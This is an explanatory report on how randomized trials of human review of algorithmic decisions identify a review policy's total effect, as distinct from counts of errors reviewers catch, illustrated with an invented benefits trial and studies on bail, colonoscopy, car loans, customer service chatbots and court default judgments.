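# What randomizing human review identifies: the effect of a review policy and the errors reviewers catch

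## Two questions about human review

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person examines an automated system's decision about a case and can change it. Public agencies use such systems to calculate benefit entitlements, and banks use them to approve credit. To find out what its reviewers achieve, an organisation can run a randomized trial that assigns some cases at random to a process with reviewers and leaves the rest to the algorithm. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of how review affects outcomes, but not a count of the mistakes reviewers correct. That count requires different data and can suggest the opposite conclusion about whether review helps.

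A trial of human review tests a review policy, a rule that sets which algorithmic decisions a person examines and with what powers, time and staff. Giving ten caseworkers an hour per file is therefore a different policy from giving them three minutes per file, even if the instruction to check the algorithm is the same.

### From a claim to a payment

A person claiming a welfare benefit, for example, sends in a form and income records. An algorithm compares these with the rules and sets an amount, which the agency's computer logs. Depending on the review policy, a caseworker may then confirm or replace that amount. The agency pays the final amount and can check some weeks later how the claimant fared.

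Four letters are enough to describe this.

- **Z** is the assignment. Z = 1 puts a claim in the review arm, the randomly chosen group that the agency handles under the review policy. Z = 0 puts it in the automated-only arm, where the algorithm's decision stands.
- **A** is the algorithm's decision, here the amount it sets.
- **D** is the final decision, the amount the agency acts on.
- **Y** is the later outcome. In the claims example Y = 1 if the claimant lacks a correct payment at day 30, and Y = 0 otherwise, so a higher average is worse.

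Z records which arm a claim was assigned to, not whether anyone opened the file. A policy may send only some of the claims in the review arm to a caseworker. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four letters, but its Z = 1 means that a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation, and a judge makes the decision in both arms.

The agency can count corrected errors only if it logs A, the algorithm's decision. If it keeps only the final amounts, A is lost wherever a caseworker changed it, and nobody can later tell a corrected mistake from a decision that was right from the start. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, asks for similar records for its own reasons. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it tells organisations to use systems that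 can deliver an audit trail of the key decision points and to keep a record of how the human reviewed the decision. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes "silent" deployment of medical decision tools, in which the tool computes and stores its recommendation even for patients whose doctor never sees it. A benefits agency that logs A for every claim likewise knows what the algorithm decided in both arms.

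Review can happen before or after a decision takes effect. The ICO's guidance concerns review afterward, when a person who has received an automated decision asks for a human to look at it again. In the claims example, the caseworker's review happens before any money is paid, so the claimant has to wait for it.

A log that names a human is also weaker evidence of review than it seems. In its findings on recruitment software, the ICO describes a process in which hiring managers weigh the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The log would show a human decision in both cases.

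### What the policy changes and what reviewers correct

People who ask whether human oversight works may be asking what having the review policy changes, or how many of the algorithm's errors reviewers corrected.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, leans towards the question about the policy. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines "effective" oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that definition, caseworkers could find many mistakes and their oversight would still be ineffective if claimants ended up no better off.

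Face recognition illustrates the question about errors. A false positive occurs when the algorithm matches photographs of two different people, and a human reviewer may be the last person able to catch it. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) found that stricter security settings reduced the number of algorithmic errors, but that reviewers became progressively less effective at catching the remaining false positives. Their success also varied significantly between algorithms of comparable accuracy. Reviewers' measured success at catching errors therefore depends partly on which errors the algorithm makes.

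### Potential outcomes and estimands

When we say that review changed something for a claimant, we are comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call these two possibilities potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given assignment, whether or not the case received that assignment. Y(1) is the claimant's outcome if the claim goes to the review arm, and Y(0) is the outcome if the same claim goes to the automated-only arm. Only one of these outcomes occurs, because each claim goes to only one arm.

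In one invented claim, the algorithm sets the amount too low, a caseworker raises it on day 12, and the correct payment arrives within the month. Here Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1, because without review the wrong amount would have gone out. In another, the algorithm sets the right amount, but the file waits in a queue before the caseworker agrees with the amount, and the payment leaves on day 34. Here Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0. The review policy left the claimant without a correct payment at day 30, even though the caseworker changed nothing.

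Decisions also have potential versions. D(1) is the final amount under the review policy, and D(0) is the final amount without it. Since no one in the automated-only arm can change the algorithm's decision, D(0) equals A. In the late-payment claim, D(1) and D(0) are the same amount, but the outcomes still differ. In their work on judges, Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that showing a judge the recommendation can affect the arrested person only through the judge's decision, which is reasonable if the arrested person does not know what the judge saw. An agency cannot assume the same about review that takes time, because the delay affects the claimant directly.

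An estimand is the quantity a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the method used and the resulting estimate. For the question about the policy, the estimand is the total effect, which is the average difference the review policy makes to outcomes through every route, or the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all the claims in the trial. With Y defined as above, a positive total effect means review did harm.

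"The effect of review" can mean more than one thing. Wang and Baiocchi show a similar ambiguity in trials where an algorithm assists a human. One of their estimands, the global treatment effect, compares having the algorithm's help on every case so far with never having had it. Another, the immediate treatment effect, is the effect of getting that help for the first time. Either could be reported as "the effect of assistance", but they differ whenever people's behaviour changes with practice. Of the 274 randomized trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed such changes.

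For the question about errors, the estimand is the number of caught errors, meaning claims in the review arm where the reviewer changed a wrong algorithmic decision A to the right decision D. This definition doesn't use Y or the automated-only arm, but it does require someone to specify what counts as a right decision.

### Random assignment and ground truth

No one can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same claim, so a trial compares groups of claims. Because claims are assigned to the two arms at random, the arms are similar on average in everything that came before assignment, including the algorithm's mistakes.

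*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with this structure in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial was designed to test whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment helps a judge decide, soon after an arrest, between release on a signed promise to return and a demand for cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff computed the score for every case. If the last digit of the case number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores and a recommendation. If it was odd, the judge received no printout. Assignment by case number is not strictly random, but only that employee knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

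The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 of 948 people on a signed promise in the group with printouts, and 705 of 943 in the group without. Arrests or other records of new criminal activity followed in 259 cases with printouts and 264 without. Imai and colleagues conclude that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what people did afterwards. The trial added an algorithm to a human's decisions, while the benefits agency in the claims example adds humans to an algorithm, but the logic of the comparison is the same.

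In a slightly updated version of the Dane County data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse, the judge went against the recommendation in 232 of the 948 hearings with a printout, choosing the milder option in 162 of them and the harsher one in 70. These disagreements cannot be counted as corrections, because the tally does not show whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

To tell whether reviewers catch errors, a study needs ground truth, meaning the correct decision for each case, established by a standard independent of the algorithm and the reviewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a demand for cash bail as wrong if the arrested person would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can apply this standard to a person who did face cash bail, a difficulty known as selective labels. They used the randomization to get around part of this problem and found that the algorithm's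 recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

The correct answer is easier to establish for benefit claims, because the rules fix an amount whether or not the agency pays it. A panel of senior caseworkers could recalculate each claim from the full file, without seeing A or D, and their answer would serve as ground truth. This would be expensive, and the panel would make some mistakes.

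### An invented trial with two answers

Everything in the following trial is invented, and the same figures return throughout the report. A benefits agency takes 20,000 claims, all from people entitled to some payment, and assigns them at random, 10,000 to the review arm and 10,000 to the automated-only arm. A panel of the kind just described establishes the correct amount for every claim. The algorithm is wrong on 800 claims in each arm. (A real lottery would rarely produce an exact tie, but it keeps the sums clean.)

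In the review arm, caseworkers change 700 of the algorithm's decisions, correcting 480 wrong amounts and replacing 220 correct amounts with wrong ones. Review also takes time, and 300 correct decisions arrive after day 30. In the automated-only arm, every decision arrives immediately.

How many of the algorithm's errors did reviewers correct? They caught 480 of 800, or 60 percent.

One question is what the review policy changed. In the review arm, 840 claimants lack a correct payment at day 30, compared with 800 in the automated-only arm. By that measure, the claimants would have done slightly better without caseworker review.

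Both answers are correct, and they come from the same claims and the same panel. The outcome in this example depends on correctness, so the two answers are in the same units and the difference between them is easy to see. An agency could instead choose an outcome such as rent arrears at day 90, which it could measure without a panel. It would then have an estimate of the total effect but would not know how many errors its caseworkers had caught.

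### Why an organisation might quote either number

Suppose the agency has to defend its caseworkers' budget. It could say that they corrected most of the algorithm's mistakes, while a critic who wants the budget eliminated could say that more people did not get the right amount of money with review than without it. Both could be telling the truth. Each would present their figure as proof of whether oversight works, but a listener who heard only one figure could not infer the other.

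Official advice covers both kinds of figure. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, includes an item on performance indicators for oversight, such as error detection rate and override frequency. The next item is the impact of oversight on the quality of decision-making. An institution could report the 480 under the item on indicators and have nothing to report under the item on impact.

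Override frequency is the least informative of these figures on its own. An override is any change a reviewer makes to the algorithm's decision, right or wrong, and the invented trial has 700 of them. The ICO's guidance suggests that, at least where people have challenged decisions, regular changes by reviewers may be a sign of trouble in the system itself, though a manager might present them as a sign of vigilance. The EDPS goes further, holding that an institution should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), a high correction rate does not necessarily amount to desirable oversight, and organisations should read such rates alongside qualitative reviews of cases. That seems right, although qualitative reviews would not reveal the total effect either,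 because a reader cannot tell from a file what would have happened to the claimant in the other arm.

Warnings that human review can do harm are now fairly common. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2024), notes that human intervention does not always improve an automated system's results and can worsen them, and it blames rigid attitudes in people who either accept the system's suggestions blindly or reject them on principle. In the claims trial, such bad judgement would show up as errors that caseworkers failed to correct or introduced themselves. But a long queue can also leave claimants worse off, even when caseworkers have excellent judgement, and the figure of 840 does not distinguish the two causes. An agency that took it as evidence of poor judgement might retrain caseworkers who instead needed more time for each case.

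## What random assignment to review identifies

In symbols, the total effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E means the average over all claims. Random assignment lets an agency learn this average even though it never sees the difference for any single claim. The argument has three steps and is easiest to follow for a trial so large that chance differences between the arms disappear.

1. The average of a difference equals the difference between the averages, so E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The agency therefore needs two separate averages, and never needs both potential outcomes for the same claim.
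2. E[Y(1)] is the average outcome if every claim went to the review arm, but the agency sees Y(1) only for the claims that did go there. Because a lottery chose those claims without regard to how they would fare, their average matches the average for all claims. In symbols, E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1) | Z = 1], where the vertical bar means "among claims with". By the same reasoning, E[Y(0)] = E[Y(0) | Z = 0].
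3. For a claim in the review arm, the outcome Y in the agency's records is Y(1). For a claim in the automated-only arm, it is Y(0). So E[Y(1) | Z = 1] = E[Y | Z = 1], and E[Y(0) | Z = 0] = E[Y | Z = 0].

Together the steps give

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0].

The right side is the average outcome in the review arm minus the average outcome in the automated-only arm, which anyone with the records can calculate. Statisticians say that a study identifies an estimand when enough data of the same kind would determine its value, so random assignment identifies the total effect.

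Step 2 is the step that fails without a lottery. Suppose, in another invented case, that managers send difficult claims, those with missing income records, to caseworkers and leave the easy ones to the algorithm. Review cuts the share of difficult claims that lack a correct payment at day 30 from 20 percent to 15 percent. Among the easy claims, the share is 5 percent. Comparing the two groups makes review appear to raise the share by 10 percentage points, when it lowered it by 5 among the claims reviewed.

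In a finite trial, random assignment leaves some chance imbalance between the arms, so the estimate has a margin of error. In the invented benefits trial, 840 claimants in one arm and 800 in the other, out of 10,000 in each, went without a correct payment. The estimated total effect of review is therefore 0.4 percentage points, in the harmful direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.2 points, so an agency with these results could not rule out that review helps slightly. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4 points, the agency would need roughly 74,000 claims in each arm.

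### Conditions

The lottery alone has to determine which arm a claim enters. If caseworkers can move worrying claims into the review arm, the reviewed claims will again tend to be more difficult than the others.

The review policy also has to stay the same during the trial. If the agency starts with an hour per file and drops to three minutes in the second month, the estimate averages over two policies and may describe neither well.

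Another condition is no interference, meaning that one claim's assignment does not change another claim's decision or outcome. If reviewing claims makes caseworkers fall behind on appeals from the automated-only arm, some of the harm from review falls on the comparison group, so the difference between the arms understates that harm.

Finally, the agency needs an outcome for every claim it assigned, or at least for a comparable share of each arm. It should also count each claim in the arm the lottery assigned it to, including review-arm claims that no caseworker opened.

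The formula does not include A, the algorithm's decision, or D, the final decision. To estimate the effect on rent arrears, an agency therefore needs only two columns of data, the arm and the arrears. It does not need ground truth or a log of overrides, or to know whether the algorithm is any good.

### What the effect includes

Y(1) is a claimant's outcome if assigned to the review arm, so the total effect includes every way review can change that outcome. A caseworker may replace the algorithm's amount. Review may also delay payment, as in the claim whose correct payment went out on day 34. Contact with the claimant can matter too. A caseworker who phones about a missing payslip may mention a second benefit the claimant didn't know about, which may leave the claimant better off even if the original amount stands.

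Review also changes what happens later. A claimant who knows that a person confirmed the amount may be less inclined to appeal, which avoids a needless appeal if the amount is right but leaves the claimant short of money if it is too low. Review also takes caseworkers' time, which the total effect includes only if the agency chooses an outcome that measures it. The estimate of 0.4 points is the net effect of every route by which review affects payment by day 30, and it doesn't show how much each route contributes.

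A manager might object that it is unfair to caseworkers to count delays against human judgement when payments are late because the queue is understaffed. Drug trials have a similar problem, since patients stop taking the drug, switch to another one or die. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH, 2020), which writes guidelines for clinical trials, addresses this problem in its E9(R1) addendum and calls these complications intercurrent events. Its training material defines them as events after the start of treatment that affect how to interpret the measurements or whether the measurements exist.

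Under the treatment policy strategy, one of several the addendum offers for such events, the analyst uses each patient's outcome whether or not the event occurred. The estimand is then the effect of assigning patients to a drug, including any stopping or switching that follows. The total effect of a review policy is the same kind of estimand, and it includes the effects of queues and appeals.

Under the hypothetical strategy, the analyst asks how patients would have fared if the event had not happened. The manager's objection reflects a preference for this kind of question, here how claimants would do under review if no file ever had to wait. That is reasonable to ask before doubling the staff. But the agency cannot answer it from the lottery alone, because the files that moved quickly may have been the easy ones. It would also need assumptions about how the slow files would have turned out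 in a shorter queue.

The agency could also use a composite strategy, which makes the event part of the outcome. For example, it could count any claim that leads to an appeal as a failure. Random assignment is enough to identify the effect on this outcome, because the strategy only redefines Y.

So whether to include delay in the effect of review depends on which question the agency wants to answer, and it should decide before it sees the results. The treatment policy strategy is not automatically the right choice. ICH leaves open whether the intention-to-treat principle, under which analysts keep patients in their assigned groups, always gives the effect that matters most to regulators and doctors. One advantage of the strategy is that it may not require a list of complications. In its *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), EIWG, a working group on estimands, reports that some people think the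 strategy can account for unexpected events. This would be useful for review, since an agency can hardly foresee everything a caseworker might do with a file.

ICH distinguishes patients who stop treatment from patients who leave the study. Researchers should decide how to handle stopped treatment when they define the estimand, whereas leaving the study creates missing data. For the agency, an unopened file is like stopped treatment and stays in the comparison. If the agency cannot trace a claimant at day 30, the claimant's outcome is missing, and no choice of estimand will recover it.

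### Changing the outcome

An agency can use one trial to estimate many total effects, one for each outcome it cares about. Review may improve some outcomes and worsen others. The table uses the invented benefits trial and adds another invented figure, 2,500 hours of caseworkers' time.

| Outcome | Review arm | Automated-only arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a wrong final amount | 540 | 800 | 260 fewer with review |
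| Claimants without a correct payment at day 30 | 840 | 800 | 40 more with review |
| Caseworker hours spent on review | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 more with review |

Review improves accuracy but slightly reduces prompt payment, and it takes nearly ten hours of work to avoid each wrong amount. Measuring a later outcome might reverse the conclusion again. A claimant who received the right amount on day 34 may have caught up on rent by day 90, while one who received too little on day 1 may still be behind.

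If the outcome is accuracy, ground truth is needed again. Even then, the difference of 260 is a net figure, equal to the 480 errors that caseworkers caught minus the 220 correct amounts that they changed to wrong ones.

### An experiment with only decisions to change

Several experiments have randomized human involvement in automated decisions, though few compare quite the same arms as the benefits trial. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) comes fairly close. In its online experiment, run in autumn 2021, 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how well American high school students had done on a maths test. Participants chose whether to receive a statistical model's estimate or another person's. Of these participants, 108 had to use the estimate unchanged as their prediction, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

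The right to adjust predictions made them slightly worse. They missed the student's true percentile rank by 18.0 points on average, compared with 17.4 when nobody could intervene (p = 0.04). The right to adjust also raised the share of choices in favour of the algorithm by 7 percentage points, from 66 percent. A firm could count the policy as a success if it wanted staff to accept a new system, but not if it wanted good predictions.

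No one was waiting for money that depended on these predictions, and no student called or appealed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how review would affect people in a real process, but the difference in accuracy has fewer possible explanations than it would in a benefits office. Participants in the arm without adjustment got a human estimate if they preferred one, so that arm was not purely automated. Sele and Chugunova limited this problem by selecting human estimates within two percentiles of the model's. Participants also saw the same information as the model and received no feedback, so a reviewer with expertise or extra documents might do better.

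### Doctors and polyps

A trial in Montreal made a similar comparison in a hospital. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for small growths in the bowel called polyps, and a laboratory can then examine the ones they remove. Software can predict the laboratory's finding from the live image. Djinbachian and colleagues (2024) randomized 467 patients in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*. In one group the software alone diagnosed tiny polyps, and in the other a doctor diagnosed them after seeing the software's diagnosis. The trial ran from September 2022 to June 2023 (Healio, *Autonomous AI bests AI-assisted endoscopists in optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, 2024).

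The software alone was right about 77.2 percent of 158 polyps, and the doctors with software about 72.1 percent of 179. The laboratory's finding was the ground truth in both groups, so accuracy did not depend on anyone's opinion of the software. The 5-point difference is uncertain. A rough calculation that treats the polyps as independent gives an interval from about 4 points in the doctors' favour to 14 in the software's. Djinbachian and colleagues designed the trial to test only whether the software alone was appreciably worse, and they concluded that it was not.

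The difference was clearer in a second outcome, the recommended wait until the next colonoscopy. The software's recommendation agreed with the one based on the laboratory's findings for 91.5 percent of patients, against 82.1 percent for the doctors. Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, suspects that this gap is an artifact. The doctors could diagnose sessile serrated lesions, a type of growth the software never chose, and this seems to explain most of the cases in which doctors set too short a wait. If Rex is right, a rule forbidding that diagnosis in tiny polyps could remove much of the doctors' disadvantage. The trial would then have measured a feature of one review policy rather than something general about doctors who work with software.

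The accuracy figures do not show how often a doctor rejected a correct reading from the software or corrected a wrong one, and they give no information about cancer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, adds that matching a comparison group whose accuracy was modest does not show that the software is safe enough to use alone.

Later colonoscopy trials have mostly addressed other questions. *Safety of artificial intelligence-assisted optical diagnosis for leaving colorectal polyps in situ* (Andrisani and Di Matteo, 2025) reports that doctors who used software to decide which polyps to leave in place did not find appreciably fewer adenomas, the polyps that can become cancerous. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes a 2026 trial in which software did not significantly improve detection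 in people with an inherited risk of bowel cancer. Trials like these test what software adds to a doctor's work, so they don't measure how much a doctor improves on the software alone, which an organisation needs to know when deciding whether to keep a reviewer.

### Replacing the underwriter

The largest of these experiments is from American car finance. In 2013 a lender launched a system that could approve and price loans without human help, and began sending each application to either the machine or a human underwriter with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the machine's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had 6.8 percent fewer defaults. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people's results worsened as loans became riskier and more complicated.

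An earlier presentation by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reports a profit rate of 26.4 percent on human loans. The machine's loans had a profit rate 2.7 percentage points higher and a default rate 1.6 points lower. They also carried an interest rate 0.44 points higher, so borrowers might not prefer them.

This experiment tested replacement rather than review, because the underwriters assessed applications from the beginning and never saw the machine's decisions. They had no chance to catch its errors, so a lender could not infer from their results how well they would do at checking the machine's riskiest loans.

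The comparison also loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Assignment balanced about 2 million applications, but Jansen and colleagues compared the performance of only the roughly 140,000 (7 percent) that became loans. Which applications became loans depended partly on whether a human or the machine underwrote them. The lender restricted loans to high-risk borrowers above 125 percent of the car's value, and human underwriters were more likely than the machine to fund loans just below that limit, to riskier borrowers. The gap in defaults therefore reflects both which borrowers got loans and how well the humans and the machine set the terms.

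The lender could make a valid comparison of profit by calculating it per application instead of per loan, counting zero profit for each application that didn't lead to a loan. This works less well for defaults, because a lender that refused everyone would have no defaults per application, and nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Khoei (2026) asks why many lenders still employ underwriters if automation does so well, and suggests that they protect against model failure when conditions change in ways missing from the training data. Her study, *When Models Fail*, tests this using the COVID-19 shock to the car loan market. It relies on comparisons over time and around cutoffs instead of random assignment, so it needs stronger assumptions than the 2013 experiment. But a randomized trial in calm years would miss any such protection.

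### Supervising a chatbot

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba randomized 647 customer service workers on Taobao, its online marketplace, in August 2024. In the treatment group, an AI system handled some routine chats while a worker watched and could take over, and the same workers handled all other chats themselves. In the control group, workers handled every chat themselves.

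The arms are nearly the reverse of those in the benefits trial. The AI did not work unsupervised in any group, so the lottery identifies the effect of introducing a supervised AI, not the effect of supervising it. Wang and colleagues compared the change in each worker's results after the launch with the change in the control group. This comparison removes lasting differences between workers.

Across all chats, service became about 3 percent faster, with no significant change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back about the same problem. But ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale in the routine chats that the AI could take on, and rose by 0.09 in the others. Treated workers switched away from the harder chats less often, presumably because the AI had taken over part of their load.

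Randomizing workers instead of chats helped here. If the lottery had assigned individual chats, the same worker would have handled chats in both arms, and the extra attention could have improved the comparison chats too.

Customers rated only 17 percent of chats, so the ratings deserve some caution. Response rates were similar in the two groups, but the AI could still have changed which customers responded. The experiment lasted only 17 days, after which Alibaba gave the system to every worker and no control group remained.

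Wang and colleagues also try to identify when human intervention works. They sort the 11,069 chats handled by the AI by whether and why a worker took over, and match each one to a similar chat from the control group. When workers took over because the AI had reached its technical limits, ratings were about the same as in the matched human chats. When they took over because an algorithm had detected a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.93 points lower.

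These comparisons are not randomized, because the lottery assigned workers, while events inside each conversation determined who took over and when. A chat that ended in frustration may have involved an unusually difficult customer, and matching on recorded characteristics cannot guarantee that the human chat it is compared with did too. The low ratings may reflect weak intervention, the AI's earlier mistakes or the customers themselves. To separate the effect of intervention from the other two, Alibaba could hold a second lottery when the algorithm raises an alarm to decide whether a worker joins the chat.

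## Counting the errors reviewers caught

The total effect of a review policy includes the effects of delays, phone calls and everything else that comes with review. To count corrections alone, the agency needs to know the algorithm's decision A, the final decision D and the correct amount for each claim. The claim then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether A was correct and whether D was correct.

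Caught errors, the wrong algorithmic decisions that reviewers corrected, are one of four cells. A missed error is a wrong algorithmic decision that was still wrong after review. An introduced error is a right decision that the reviewer changed to a wrong one. All other claims were decided correctly both before and after review. The 10,000 claims in the review arm of the invented benefits trial divide as follows:

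| | Final amount right | Final amount wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's amount right | 8,980 right throughout | 220 introduced errors | 9,200 |
| Algorithm's amount wrong | 480 caught errors | 320 missed errors | 800 |

When a caseworker replaces one wrong amount with another, the claim counts as both an override and a missed error. No caseworker in the invented trial does this, so the 480 caught errors and 220 introduced errors add up to all 700 overrides.

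The capture rate is the number of caught errors divided by all algorithmic errors in a stated set of cases, here 480 of 800, or 60 percent. The introduced-error rate is the share of correct algorithmic decisions that reviewers changed to wrong ones, here 220 of 9,200, or 2.4 percent. The share of overrides that were correct is 480 of 700, or 69 percent. Although the introduced-error rate is much lower than the capture rate, it applies to more than eleven times as many claims, so the errors caseworkers introduced cancel almost half of those they caught.

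The face recognition results showed that a capture rate is specific to both the algorithm and the reviewers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* found that even untrained people could spot some of a face recognition system's false matches. Testing standards for such systems, including the ISO/IEC 19795 series, focus on the accuracy of the algorithm. So a police force that buys a system with good test results has to find out how many of the remaining errors its own staff would notice.

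### What overrides leave out

Suppose a second office also handles 10,000 claims with the same 800 algorithmic errors, and its caseworkers also make 700 overrides, but they catch 300 errors and introduce 400. That leaves 900 wrong amounts, more than the algorithm alone would have produced, compared with 540 in the first office. A manager who counted only overrides would see no difference between the two teams.

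Checking whether the overrides were right would distinguish these two offices, but it would not show how many errors caseworkers missed. If a panel rechecked only the 700 claims that caseworkers changed in the first office, it would find the 480 errors they caught and the 220 they introduced, but not the 320 they missed, which are among the 9,300 claims they left alone. The panel would find the same thing if the algorithm had made 500 errors, of which caseworkers caught 96 percent, or 2,000, of which they caught 24 percent.

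*To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI research, had the same problem with a software checker. The checker reported 316 potential mistakes, and people went through them to see which were real. This gave the checker's precision, which corresponds to the share of overrides that were right, but not its recall, which corresponds to the capture rate, because no one had a list of the mistakes it missed.

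The agency can estimate how many errors reviewers missed without rechecking every claim. If the panel redecides a random 1,000 of the 9,300 unchanged claims, it should find about 34 missed errors, which suggests around 316 in all. Because the panel finds so few, the margin of error is wide, and the agency could say only that the capture rate is between a little over half and nearly 70 percent.

### Why the count needs no lottery

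Each of the four cells depends only on A, D and the correct amount, and all three exist for the same claim. The count requires no unobserved potential outcome, because the decision without review, D(0), is A. Every number in the table above, and the 60 percent, would stay the same if the agency threw away the automated-only arm. An agency that had never run a trial could calculate the 60 percent from its ordinary files.

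The agency needs the correct amount for every claim it counts, or for a random sample of them. It also has to say which claims it counted, because a policy may send only flagged claims to a caseworker, and the capture rate among flagged claims can differ from the rate among all claims.

### Asking experts to decide again

One way to establish the correct amount is to have experts decide the claims again, as the panel in the benefits trial did. It matters that the experts don't see A or D, because someone who has just read an answer tends to find reasons for it. Past decisions are a poor substitute because they may contain the mistakes the agency wants to count.

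*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with court files from Los Angeles. A court can issue a default judgment when a person does not respond to a lawsuit, often one over an unpaid debt. The law still requires the creditor to prove certain things, such as that the claim isn't too old. Court attorneys check up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, spending an average of four minutes on each.

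Worledge and colleagues trained law students to check 188 such cases against seven legal requirements, which took about 14 minutes per case. Three students independently answered whether each requirement was met, and the majority answer became the ground truth. For the five requirements where any defects turned up, pairs of students agreed on 88 to 97 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was lower, at 0.50 to 0.77. When defects are rare, two people can agree on most cases by finding nothing wrong, yet often disagree about which cases are defective.

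The court had granted all 188 judgments. Of these, 92 came from a random sample of requests, and the students found that six of the 92 had defects that should have ruled out any judgment. If Worledge and colleagues had treated the court's decisions as correct, they would have counted none of these six as errors.

Even a careful panel distorts the count when errors are rare. Suppose the benefits panel mistakes 1 percent of the algorithm's correct amounts for errors. This adds 92 false errors to the 800 real ones. Caseworkers left nearly all of those 92 amounts unchanged, so nearly all would count as missed errors. The measured capture rate would drop from 60 percent to about 54 percent. Asking a third expert to settle disagreements helps but adds to the cost.

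### Law students with and without an assistant

Worledge and colleagues used this ground truth in an experiment on AI assistance for court review. They randomly assigned 66 other law students to review files with or without an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the relevant passages. Each student had 12 cases and up to 10 minutes per case, and each group produced 204 reviews.

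The defects in these files are errors by creditors rather than by an algorithm, but the counts have the same structure. The table's counts of defects found are calculated from the percentages that Worledge and colleagues report.

| Effect of the defect | Reviews of defective files | Found without assistant | Found with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules out a judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Reduces the amount | 18 | 11 | 17 |
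| Requires the creditor to amend the filing | 44 | 38 | 39 |

The rate for the most serious defects rose from 73 to 82 percent, a difference of only one review. The improvement in the second row is larger, at six reviews out of 18. Assistance also reduced false alarms about the most serious defects. Unaided students wrongly rejected 18 percent of the files without such a defect, compared with 9 percent for aided students.

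On one requirement, the date of the last payment, students without the assistant found 29 of 32 defects and rejected about 70 files. Students with the assistant found 31 and rejected about 54. Both groups caught nearly all the defects, and the main difference was that 57 percent of rejections were correct with the assistant, compared with 41 percent without it.

Worledge and colleagues could calculate the assistant's accuracy without a randomized group in which it decided alone, because they had its recommendation and the correct answer for every file. The assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven, by one to three percentage points, but Worledge and colleagues do not claim that these differences are statistically significant.

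Students who had the assistant caught most of its mistakes, which can be measured from their decisions and the ground truth alone. For each requirement, however, they accepted a few wrong recommendations on files that students without the assistant had judged correctly. Detecting this over-reliance required the unaided group, because it depends on what reviewers would have done without the advice.

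A few features of the experiment affect the counts. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the unanswered requirements as satisfied, so a defect could be counted as missed only because the student was slow. The students were also new to this kind of review, while court staff often have months of experience but less time per case.

### Planting errors

An organisation that cannot afford a panel can plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch. It takes cases with known answers, alters some of them and mixes them with the normal work. Establishing which of these cases contain errors takes little work because the organisation decided where to put them.

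*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of the AI ratings it showed to experts who were rating teaching videos. An error counted as caught if the expert scored their agreement with the AI at 2 or below. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the AI's correct ratings. They caught 29 percent of errors that were off by two points and 55 percent of those off by four, so the capture rate depends heavily on the size of the errors the organisation chooses to plant.

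The experts often noticed a problem without acting on it. They revised 21 percent of their own ratings where the AI's rating contained a planted error and 17 percent where it was correct. The experts' results would be well below 44 percent if only the errors they corrected were counted.

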